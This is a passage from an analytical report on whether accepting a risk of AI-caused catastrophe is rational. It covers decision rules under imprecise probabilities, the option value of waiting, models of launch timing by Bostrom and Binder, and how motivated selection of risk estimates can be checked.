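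Some critics of maximality want justification to come in degrees. When the range crosses 5%, they would say that one option has somewhat more support than the other, rather than call the comparison undecided. A simple measure is the middle of the range of expected values. For 0.5% to 8% this is +0.15, which slightly favours accepting, and for 0.5% to 60% it is −5.05, which strongly favours declining. Small changes in the ends of the range cause only small changes in the result. But the measure assumes that the best and worst cases deserve equal weight, which needs an argument. Its ranking of two options can also reverse when the same uncertain background event affects both.

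*Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that does well enough across the largest share of the set of probabilities. The rule comes from the RAND researchers' work. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They prefer a fixed standard for "well enough" because a standard based on regret can change when somebody adds another option. They also find a fixed standard more natural when the aim is to avoid catastrophe.

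With only two options, the result depends heavily on that standard, which the method itself doesn't supply. If an acceptable option must have an expected value of at least −1, declining qualifies across the whole range from 0.5% to 60%, while accepting qualifies only up to 10%, so the rule favors declining. For the two narrower ranges, both options always qualify, and the rule leaves the choice open. If the standard is +0.2 instead, declining never qualifies and accepting qualifies up to 4%, so the rule favors accepting even when the range reaches 60%, which would be reckless.

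The "share" of a set also needs a definition. An older rule, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in 1966, picks the option that is best across the largest share of the probabilities. For a range of 0.12% to 20%, accepting the risk is best across 25% of the range if every percentage point counts equally, but across 73% if every doubling of the probability does. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure brings back the weights that the range was meant to avoid, which would again produce a single average. They suggest that such a measure might describe a set's size without implying how likely each member is to be right, but they aren't sure that this will persuade people. Anyone applying Starr's rule to the published AI estimates would still have to explain why a step from 1% to 2% should count as much as a step from 10% to 20%, or only a tenth as much.

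## Comparing acceptance now with waiting to learn more

Few real decisions are limited to accepting the risk of AI catastrophe now or declining it for good, the two options this report has mostly compared so far. A company can hold back a finished system for six months, and a government can allow development up to some level and then reassess. If the risk is 3% and the break-even probability is 5%, accepting now is better than never building the technology, but it may be worse than waiting two years and then deciding.

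### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting by thinking about forests and wetlands. An ordinary cost-benefit study compares the expected value of clearing a forest with that of preserving it and picks the higher. Claude Henry (1974) and, separately, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison is biased towards clearing when clearing is irreversible and better information is coming.

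The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Preserving it is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but clearing it today gives up that choice.

*Option value* is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as a difference:

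option value = expected value of choosing after the facts are known − value of the best choice on present expectations

Leaving aside any losses from delay, the value of waiting to learn more is never negative, because a person can always ignore what she learns. It is zero if she learns nothing, and it doesn't depend on her disliking risk. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the matching rule for business: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information is worth.

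### Two cases with a full answer

In the worked case, accepting is worth 1 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of AI-caused human extinction by 2100. Suppose waiting reveals whether the true risk is 0.5%, 5% or 60%. The decision-maker then accepts at 0.5%, which is worth 0.9, and declines at 60%, which is worth 0. At 5%, both choices are worth 0.

| | Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% | Weights of 90%, 7% and 3% |
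|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Accept now | −0.56 | +0.48 |
| Decline for good | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the answer, then choose | 0.54 less the cost of delay | 0.81 less the cost of delay |
| Highest cost of delay worth paying | 0.54 | 0.33 |

With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, she shouldn't accept now, but declining for good would give up a 60% chance of gaining 0.9. Waiting is better than both if the loss from the delay is less than 0.54.

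In the other column, which is more awkward for supporters of acceptance, the mean risk of 2.6% is well below the break-even probability, so accepting now has a clearly positive expected value. Waiting is still better unless the delay reduces expected value by more than 0.33, a third of the value of success. The whole advantage of waiting comes from the 3% chance that the 60% view is right. Accepting would then be worth −11, so avoiding it adds 3% of 11, or 0.33, to the expected value. If each year of delay subtracts 0.03, she should be willing to wait up to 11 years for the answer, although she will probably end up accepting.

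### When waiting gives only part of the answer

Both results depend on the very strong assumption that waiting reveals the true risk. The next few years are more likely to bring test results that favour one view over another without proving it. Even the answer to one of the best questions in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts would reduce their disagreement only slightly by 2030.

Suppose a safety test provides only partial information. Its result is either alarming or reassuring, and 75% of the time it correctly indicates whether the 60% view is true. With the weights of 90%, 7% and 3%, an alarming result raises the mean risk from 2.6% to about 5.8%, so she declines. A reassuring result lowers it to 1.4%, so she accepts. Ignoring the loss from delay, waiting for the test is worth 0.525, only 0.045 more than accepting now. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse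 tests.

| How often the test is right | Gain from waiting, weights of 60/30/10 | Gain from waiting, weights of 90/7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 |

A test that is right two times in three has no value here, because it would change her estimate but not by enough to cross 5% in either case, and she would make the same choice whatever the result. At 0.03 a year, the 75% test justifies a delay of about four years with the more pessimistic weights and 18 months with the others. The argument that we should wait until we know more is therefore incomplete until someone says what they expect to learn, by when, and which result would change the decision.

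Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his models of when to launch superintelligence. The decision-maker starts with the seven equally likely risks described earlier, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one of his eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because reassuring results let her launch sooner. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to making the tests weak and infrequent. He also points out that testing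 helps only if the people in charge will act on bad results.

The usual case for waiting can disappear if the information comes only from going ahead. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers a decision-maker who can learn only through an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. Some evidence about advanced AI probably also comes only from going ahead, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. But building a system and releasing it are separate steps, and much of the evidence should be available once the system is built. How much of the option value of waiting remains depends on how safely people can study a powerful system before they release it.

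### Other existential risks and Binder's rule

Waiting also has downsides. The simplest model of them comes from Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites among earlier work on timing. It counts only extinction, so the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. The model assumes a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Superintelligence would remove that risk if it succeeded but cause extinction if it failed, and safety work steadily lowers the chance of failure.

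Suppose that the chance of failure is now 3%, that safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, and that the background risk is 0.1% a year. Another year of waiting removes about 0.3 percentage points of AI risk and adds about 0.1 points of background risk, so waiting is better. Once the AI risk is down to 1%, a year of safety work removes only 0.1 points, which the background risk cancels, and it's time to launch. In general, if *b* is the yearly background risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk, the best moment comes when

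AI risk = *b* / (*b* + *r*)

| Yearly background risk | AI risk falls 2% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 33% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

Several of these thresholds are a few percent, so someone who cares only about humanity's survival can rationally accept a risk of that size. But the same rule can also count against accepting such a risk now. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, someone who faces a 3% risk should wait about 11 years. Waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 97.0% to 97.9%, a gain that doesn't show up in a comparison of "now" with "never".

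The rule depends on two numbers that nobody knows well, and the thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than 150. The background risk should include only dangers that a successful AI would remove. If superintelligence did nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war, that risk would be no reason to hurry.

Thresholds also differ between decision-makers. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war may face a background risk of 1% a year, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. That government would launch once the AI risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. A published safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 6% could then do harm, because it would bring the risk low enough for the government to launch.

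### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom's timing model has the same structure but a much higher cost of delay, because it counts everybody who dies of ordinary causes while humanity waits. Each person's yearly chance of dying is 2.5% before launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. The decision-maker should launch when

AI risk = (mortality before launch − mortality after launch) / (mortality before launch + *r*)

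With safety progress of 10% a year, the answer is 18.6%, compared with about 1% under Binder's rule and a background risk of 0.1%. A risk of 5% justifies no delay at all unless safety work is cutting it by more than about 37% a year. Some of the best delays in Bostrom are:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
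| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, it takes 69 years to halve, and most people now alive would die before then. If it falls by 90% a year, a 50% risk drops to 5% in a year, and waiting longer gains little. Long delays are best at intermediate rates of progress, where each extra year still removes a worthwhile amount of risk.

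The result for slow progress holds only when launching now is better than never launching. Without discounting, this is true of any risk below Bostrom's 97%. With his 3% discount rate, a 50% risk is above the break-even point, and someone facing it with progress of 1% a year should wait 29 years. In the worked case, a mean risk of 7.8% is also above the break-even point. Slow progress is then a reason to decline or to wait a long time, so Bostrom's finding is not a general argument for speed.

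Bostrom's mortality figure also overstates the harm of short delays. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but only about 62 million people, less than 0.8% of the world's population, die each year, because most people's deaths are decades away. Using 0.8% instead, with safety progress still at 10% a year, lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. The best delay for a 20% risk then grows from eight months to several years, depending on how fast mortality rises as today's population ages. Bostrom does advise readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

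He also drops the assumption of steady progress. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study it directly, so he assumes the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5% and 1.3 years for a risk of 20%. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before release.

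*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is less favourable to a late pause. In its model, stronger systems can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained late has less time to go out of date. But postponing the pause leaves the earlier period unprotected and means pausing when systems are more dangerous. Postponing is better only if stronger systems do help research and knowledge gained early would have gone out of date.

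Medicine could also change these results. Yudkowsky argues in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that now and never are not the only options, because gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI tools and brain preservation could save many people who would otherwise die during a delay. He also argues that delay causes no additional deaths, since superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. That argument works only if disaster is nearly certain. If the risk is 3%, most of the people who died during a delay would have lived had superintelligence been built sooner.

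The point about medicine holds at any level of risk, and Bostrom largely agrees, saying that progress in longevity medicine or in freezing the dead for later revival would lengthen the best delay. He notes, though, that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. In the scenario where the system exists today, if mortality fell to the post-launch level, the best pause for a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3.

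### Haggstrom's reply

Haggstrom finds the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances, and his reply in *Full speed ahead!* mainly criticizes what Bostrom's model leaves out. He thinks that leaving future generations for later work lets Bostrom defend any alarming result as merely what one perspective implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, because a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before the second analysis is published.

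The model leaves out even some wishes of living people. Bostrom does consider that people care about one another, but he argues that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Haggstrom answers that he cares about people not yet born, and that the calculation leaves out this wish even though he is alive.

Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the perspective all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex view and notes that his earlier papers worked out the opposite perspective, in which future generations dominate. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't justify the short delays as advice, because anyone who gives even moderate weight to humanity's survival has to use a threshold between Bostrom's and Binder's. With safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's threshold is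 18.6% and Binder's is about 1%.

Delay would also allow time to seek the consent of a solid majority of humanity, which Haggstrom demands and which nobody can obtain after a launch. This use of delay is separate from safety research, and neither model includes it.

### When a pause might add to the risk

The comparison so far assumes that waiting lowers the risk from AI or at least leaves it unchanged. The OECD notes a similar problem with climate change, where delaying a decision avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming. Bostrom lists many ways an AI pause could backfire. It could come too early and use up people's willingness to pause again, or shift the work to military projects and less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous jump in progress when it ends.

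A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would remove the option of accepting the risk later. With the weights of 90%, 7% and 3%, and if the pause fully resolves the uncertainty about the risk, waiting is still better than accepting now unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 41%. This threshold doesn't account for the other drawbacks of waiting.

Less careful rivals are a bigger problem. Suppose that a careful developer could launch now at a 2.6% risk of extinction, or pause for a year and launch at 1.6%. A rival's system carries a 6% risk, and whoever launches first settles the outcome. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches during the pause, the total risk after pausing is

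(1 − *q*) × 1.6% + *q* × 6%

This equals 2.6% when *q* is about 23%. A developer who thinks *q* could be anything from 10% to 50% can't say whether her pause would help, because it might lower the total risk by 0.6 percentage points or raise it by 1.2.

Launching now is worth 0.48. If a year's delay reduces the value by 0.03, pausing is worth between 0.21 and 0.56, so the maximality rule permits either choice. The worst-case rule, usually thought of as cautious, favours launching because the worst outcome here comes from pausing. Declining for good wouldn't give her the safe zero of the earlier cases, since the rival would carry on.

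This uncertainty favours launching only if launching is treated as the default. Anyone who rejects a pause because it might do harm may have to reject acceptance for the same reason, since estimates of its risk also vary. The case for pausing also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom most favours one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because it would end automatically when a competitor caught up, but he puts current leads at a few months. An international agreement could last longer and lower *q*, but it would be more likely to become permanent. If inspectors could verify that rivals had stopped, so that *q* was at most 15%, pausing would be better across the whole range.

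More safety research wouldn't by itself settle whether to wait. Even if the year's pause made the careful developer's system perfectly safe, a 50% chance of being overtaken would leave the total risk at 3%, higher than the 2.6% she started with.

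## Checking whether the estimate was chosen to suit the verdict

Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk must choose which experts to trust, which disaster to count and by what date, what to assume about the pace of progress, and how to average the answers. Reasonable people make these choices differently, which leaves room for *motivated selection*, or choosing an estimate, knowingly or not, because of the verdict it supports. This can happen without anyone inventing or misquoting a number.

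The easiest way to choose an estimate that suits a verdict is to stop searching once one turns up. Suppose half of the published estimates are below a 5% break-even probability and half are above it. Someone who hopes to accept the risk and reads them in random order has a 94% chance of finding one below 5% among the first four. Someone who hopes to decline has the same chance of finding one above 5%. Even if only one estimate in five were below 5%, the first person would have an 89% chance of finding one in ten tries. She could then quote a serious forecaster correctly, but a listener could infer only that at least one such estimate exists.

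Checking some estimates more closely than others has the same effect and is harder to notice. Every published estimate has faults, such as a vaguely defined event or an unrepresentative panel. A reader who looks for faults only in the estimates she dislikes will find good reasons to discard them, and she will keep the ones she likes.

### One survey, three verdicts

A single survey can contain estimates that support any verdict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert put the risk that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5% overall, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the payoffs of the worked case apply to this event, accepting the risk is worth +0.6 at 2%, 0 at 5% and −1 at 10%.

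The experts, event, date and average are the same in all three cases, and there is a respectable reason for using each figure. A supporter of acceptance can say that new technology usually spreads slowly, an opponent can say that AI keeps advancing faster than forecast, and someone who would rather not take sides can use the overall figure.

A conditional estimate is the right one only for someone confident that the condition will hold. Anyone less sure needs a probability for each scenario, which LEAP doesn't quite provide. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on an online forum, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matches reality. The institute first reported the 23% as a plain probability and changed the wording after critics objected. The critics were right, because expecting 23% of panellists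 to choose the rapid scenario isn't the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance.

The benefits also have to come from the same scenario as the risk. The AI in LEAP's slow scenario is a capable assistant, but it is unlikely to cure most diseases or multiply economic growth. If its gain is 0.3 instead of 1 and the loss stays at 19, the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 1.6%, and a 2% risk is no longer acceptable. Taking the risk from the slow scenario and the benefits from the rapid one is probably the easiest mistake for a supporter to make, since both estimates come from serious sources. An opponent can make the reverse mistake by setting the 10% risk against the benefits of the slow scenario.

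Changing the date gives still more room to pick a figure that suits the verdict. With three dates and three conditions, LEAP published nine medians for this event. Six are below 5%, two are exactly 5% and one is above. A supporter could truthfully write that most of the panel's figures are below 5%, although several are low only because they leave out most of the century. A campaigner could answer that the same panel's median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, which sounds far worse than 10%.

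### Experiments on wanted conclusions

The review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposed that people who want a particular conclusion reach it through the memories they search and the rules they use to weigh evidence, but only if they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. That limit is weak when a single survey supplies a reasonable-looking justification for each of three verdicts.

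The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people stop searching once they have the answer they want. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces a description of two of their 1992 experiments. In one, people put saliva on a test strip that supposedly revealed a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped for green stared at it much longer before they accepted the result.

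In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from cards that held mostly damning information. They turned the cards over one at a time and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Surprise, not just wishes, might explain the saliva result. Most people think they are healthy, so a strip that indicates disease is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result twice. Similarly, an economist with good grounds for thinking AI safe isn't necessarily biased when she examines a 20% estimate more closely than a 1% one.

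Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, separated the two explanations by finding people whose wishes and beliefs conflicted. All 36 participants expected to have children and believed that home care was better for children than day care, but half of them planned to use day care. Everyone read about two fictional studies that used different methods, one favouring home care and the other favouring day care. The researchers swapped which method favoured which kind of care, so that neither kind always had the better study design behind it.

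The participants who planned on day care rated a study more highly when it favoured day care, although they had earlier believed that home care was better. Both groups read equally mixed evidence. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant no difference and 9 meant that home care was far superior, the average belief of those who planned on day care fell from 7.72 to 4.89, while the average for those who planned on home care fell only from 7.89 to 7.17. With 18 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and Bastardi and colleagues asked for tests in other areas. The participants had chosen their own childcare plans, so those who planned on day care may have held their original belief less firmly.

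Later work supports the same conclusion. The Behavioral Scientist's *We see what we desire, not what we believe* describes research in which people showed little or no bias towards evidence that merely confirmed their existing beliefs, and attributes the distortion to desire. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, found that people judged a scientific explanation more harshly if it was morally offensive, even after allowing for how likely they had thought it beforehand. Offering money for accurate judgements didn't remove the effect.

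The most useful experiments for AI risk assign people to a side at random, so that the two sides don't begin with different beliefs. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and assigned each to be either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a real judge had awarded, which was $30,560, and were rewarded for coming close. In the team's earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice those of defendants.

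Some of the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Among them, plaintiffs guessed only $4,676 more than defendants on average, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. Among the students who made no such list, the gap was $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In an earlier experiment, just telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

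A replication gives reason to distrust the size of these effects. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a related experiment from 1995 in which people learned which side they were on either before or after reading the case. Those who knew beforehand again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis assigned most of the probability to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success. That seems generous, although the difference was in the same direction and was fully explained by people weighing the legal arguments in their own favour. They did not retest the effect of listing weaknesses, which is the finding that matters most for a checking procedure.

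Expertise probably doesn't protect much against this bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, note earlier research finding that lawyers are also prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements when they represent a side. None of these experiments asked about extinction, so they can't show how far off any AI forecaster's figure is. But given their results, it is unwise to rely on a forecaster's sincerity, or her knowledge of the bias, as a safeguard.

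### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and described how people at NASA had estimated the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

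There was good evidence against the managers' estimate. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have started from the verdict that the shuttle was fit to carry people and worked back to a probability.

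His figures for the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail complicate the picture of honest engineers and deluded managers:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

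Estimators with a larger stake in the engine tended to give lower estimates, and the manufacturer's own engineers came closer to management's estimate than to the consultant's. But four estimates are too few to prove much.

The appendix also describes people changing the definition of failure. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's engines cracked, officials argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. AI forecasters have the same freedom to choose whether "catastrophe" means mass death, extinction or disempowerment.

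Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to secure funds, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. He didn't decide between the two explanations, and his criticism of the figure doesn't depend on which is true.

Both groups appear to have been too optimistic. The space news site collectSPACE reported a later NASA safety analysis that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA's record of the work, explains that the analysts drew on 30 years of operating the shuttle, which nobody had in 1986. The flights up to that point couldn't have shown that 1 in 100 was too low. A run of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 800 times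 as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, but about as likely at 1 in 100 as at the rates in the later analysis.

NASA's example does not show that everyone who builds a dangerous technology understates the risk a thousandfold. NASA's managers had ignored a large record of similar rockets, which AI forecasters don't have. Several heads of AI companies have also published high figures, whereas NASA's managers published a tiny one. And the selection of historical examples can be as biased as the selection of estimates. This case is famous because the shuttle exploded. When managers overrule worried engineers and nothing goes wrong, no presidential commission reports on it, so a collection of famous disasters will make managers look worse than they are.

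### Who gains from which figure

Developers and investors gain from a low estimate of the risk if it keeps regulators away. A high estimate brings campaigners donations and attention, and safety researchers' jobs depend partly on the danger being real.

Many critics think that AI companies gain from high risk estimates too. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning of extinction also advertises extraordinary power. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors, and *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) says that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms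 of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls the timing suspicious, because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen in the days around those warnings. That is some evidence against the theory that warning of doom benefits AI companies, although a company could still gain later from rules that hurt its smaller rivals. The larger problem is that if a low estimate shows that a company wants to avoid regulation and a high one shows that it wants publicity, no estimate could count against the charge of bias. The critics have interests too. Lennard wants attention for harms that AI is already causing, and so does Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, so both have a reason to want readers to dismiss the extinction figures. That doesn't make them wrong about present harms or about the figures.

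Besides money, the wish to avoid moral responsibility can be a motive. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that part of him actively resisted thinking about the subject, because he feared having to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everybody within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

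He compares this to his experience with *Animal Liberation*, by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone had told him that anyone who read it would become a vegetarian, so he never read it and kept eating meat. Years later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then began to care more about the animals, which was easier once he had already given up most of what that would require.

Gowers says he has got past that phase. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, read a book on the danger that he had been avoiding, and is still very unsure how worried to be. One person's memory of his motives is weak evidence about other people's. But he describes a kind of selection that comparing published estimates could not reveal, because he never chose an estimate. It also works against high estimates among people with no financial stake in AI.

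### Leaders who state a high figure and carry on

Shendruk lists a probability of doom of 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Musk, who both run companies that build advanced AI. Both estimates exceed a break-even probability of 5%, so their behaviour looks like either hypocrisy or self-deception, though they could explain it in other ways.

They may have a higher break-even probability. Jones's model gives 29% if AI speeds up growth and halves the death rate, so somebody who accepted its assumptions could consistently tolerate a 25% risk of extinction. They may also not mean extinction. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and a disaster that leaves most people alive is a smaller loss, so its break-even probability is higher.

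Developers most often need the explanation that their rivals would carry on without them. Suppose an executive believes the risk of extinction is 20% if her company stays in the race and 22% if it leaves the field to less careful competitors. With the payoffs of the worked case, and assuming somebody builds the technology either way, staying is worth −3 and leaving −3.4. She should stay, even though 20% is four times the break-even probability. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar pressure on firms that want to keep people in charge of decisions but face competitors that let AI make them.

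Every developer can say it stays in the race because its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be the most careful one. Outsiders can check this explanation, because an executive who stays only because of her rivals should welcome an enforceable agreement that stops every developer, including her own. The September 2026 call for a slowdown fits the explanation, although a call commits developers to little until a binding rule follows. An executive who relies on a high break-even probability should be able to say what it is. If she says she stays because of her rivals but opposes every enforceable limit, or if she has never named a risk at which she would stop, outsiders have better grounds for suspecting bias than the high figure gives them.

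### Why a motive doesn't refute an estimate

The sociologist Robert Merton described a set of norms that scientists share. One of them, as MacCoun (1998) explains in a review of research on bias, is that people should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, not by the personal attributes of whoever makes it. A developer's argument that AI is safe can be sound even if she stands to make a fortune from it, so readers who can examine the argument don't need to consider her motives.

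The norm is harder to follow when a number comes without an argument. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has, and Shendruk thinks that only the speaker's reputation backs it up. If that is so, the listener is relying on testimony, and a witness's interests do matter to how much her testimony is worth. (Gold also objects that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who gave a figure above 10%, left college only in 2019. That is the sort of argument Merton's norm forbids.)

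A speaker's bias matters less than people tend to think. It can make a statement worthless as evidence for what it claims, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite. Suppose a listener gives a 10% probability to the view that AI is very dangerous, and then hears an executive say that AI is safe. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 10%. The executive's bias is no reason to move to 15%.

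What most interested people say still depends somewhat on the evidence. Suppose the executive would say "safe" 95% of the time when AI is safe and 80% of the time when it is very dangerous. A listener who put the chance that AI is very dangerous at 10% should lower it to about 8.6% on hearing her say "safe". If she said "dangerous" instead, the listener should raise it to about 31%, because she would so rarely say that without cause. This is why admissions against interest impress people. The dispute over whether warnings of doom help AI companies matters for the same reason, since a warning that raises the share price isn't an admission against interest.

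### A checking procedure and how people could cheat

Accusations about motive rarely settle anything, so it is more useful to limit how freely anyone can choose an estimate to suit their verdict. The procedure below works the same way whether a person wants to accept the risk or decline it.

**One check is to write down the break-even probability before looking at estimates of the risk.** Anyone who expects the benefits to depend on the pace of progress needs a separate figure for each scenario. But almost everyone who would do this already knows the well-known estimates. A supporter of accepting the risk who remembers LEAP's 5% can work backwards to a break-even probability of 6%. Publishing the payoffs she assumed makes that a little harder, because she then has to defend the claim that extinction is less than 16 times as bad as success is good. She could also write several versions and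 show people only one.

**The plan should specify the panel, event, date, condition and pooling method.** The pooling method matters because the choice between a mean and a median can reverse the verdict by itself. Somebody who already knows the results can choose the rule that gives the answer she wants, so it is better to commit to a figure that doesn't exist yet. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute updates its AI models' forecasts every week, and she could commit to whatever it publishes on a date three months away. But forecasts for 2100 usually move slowly, so in September she could roughly guess December's figure.

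**One check is to report the verdict under every reasonable combination of choices.** Two events, two dates, three conditions and three averages already give 36 verdicts. People can cheat by calling only the convenient choices reasonable, or by adding near-duplicates so that most combinations agree with them. Six of LEAP's nine medians are below 5%, for example, but that count means little. Reporting which choices change the verdict is more informative. For LEAP's 2100 figures, changing the assumed pace of progress is enough to change it.

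A person can guard against choosing an estimate to suit her verdict by naming in advance the estimate that would reverse it. If her break-even probability is 8%, she might promise to decline the risk if LEAP's overall figure for 2100 rises above that. The promise doesn't constrain her if she picks a source whose estimate will never change, or evidence that could arrive only after the launch. She can also reinterpret the evidence when it comes, as shuttle officials did when they decided that a cracked blade wasn't a failed one, so other people need a dated copy of her promise.

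**An opponent chooses the inputs.** This step has the best experimental support, but the support is indirect. Babcock and colleagues had people list the weaknesses in their own case, and nobody has tested letting the other side choose the AI estimates. A supporter can cheat by finding a friendly opponent, and a hostile opponent can cheat by choosing Yampolskiy's 99.99%, which would defeat any case for acceptance. An estimate of zero would likewise defeat any case for declining. The two sides therefore need to agree on a list of admissible estimates before either calculates anything, and the opponent should choose only from that list. If the list includes LEAP's three figures for 2100 and the opponent picks the 10%, the supporter has to explain why slower progress is more likely, and she can't use the benefits of fast progress in her answer.

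## Building an upper estimate that can be defended

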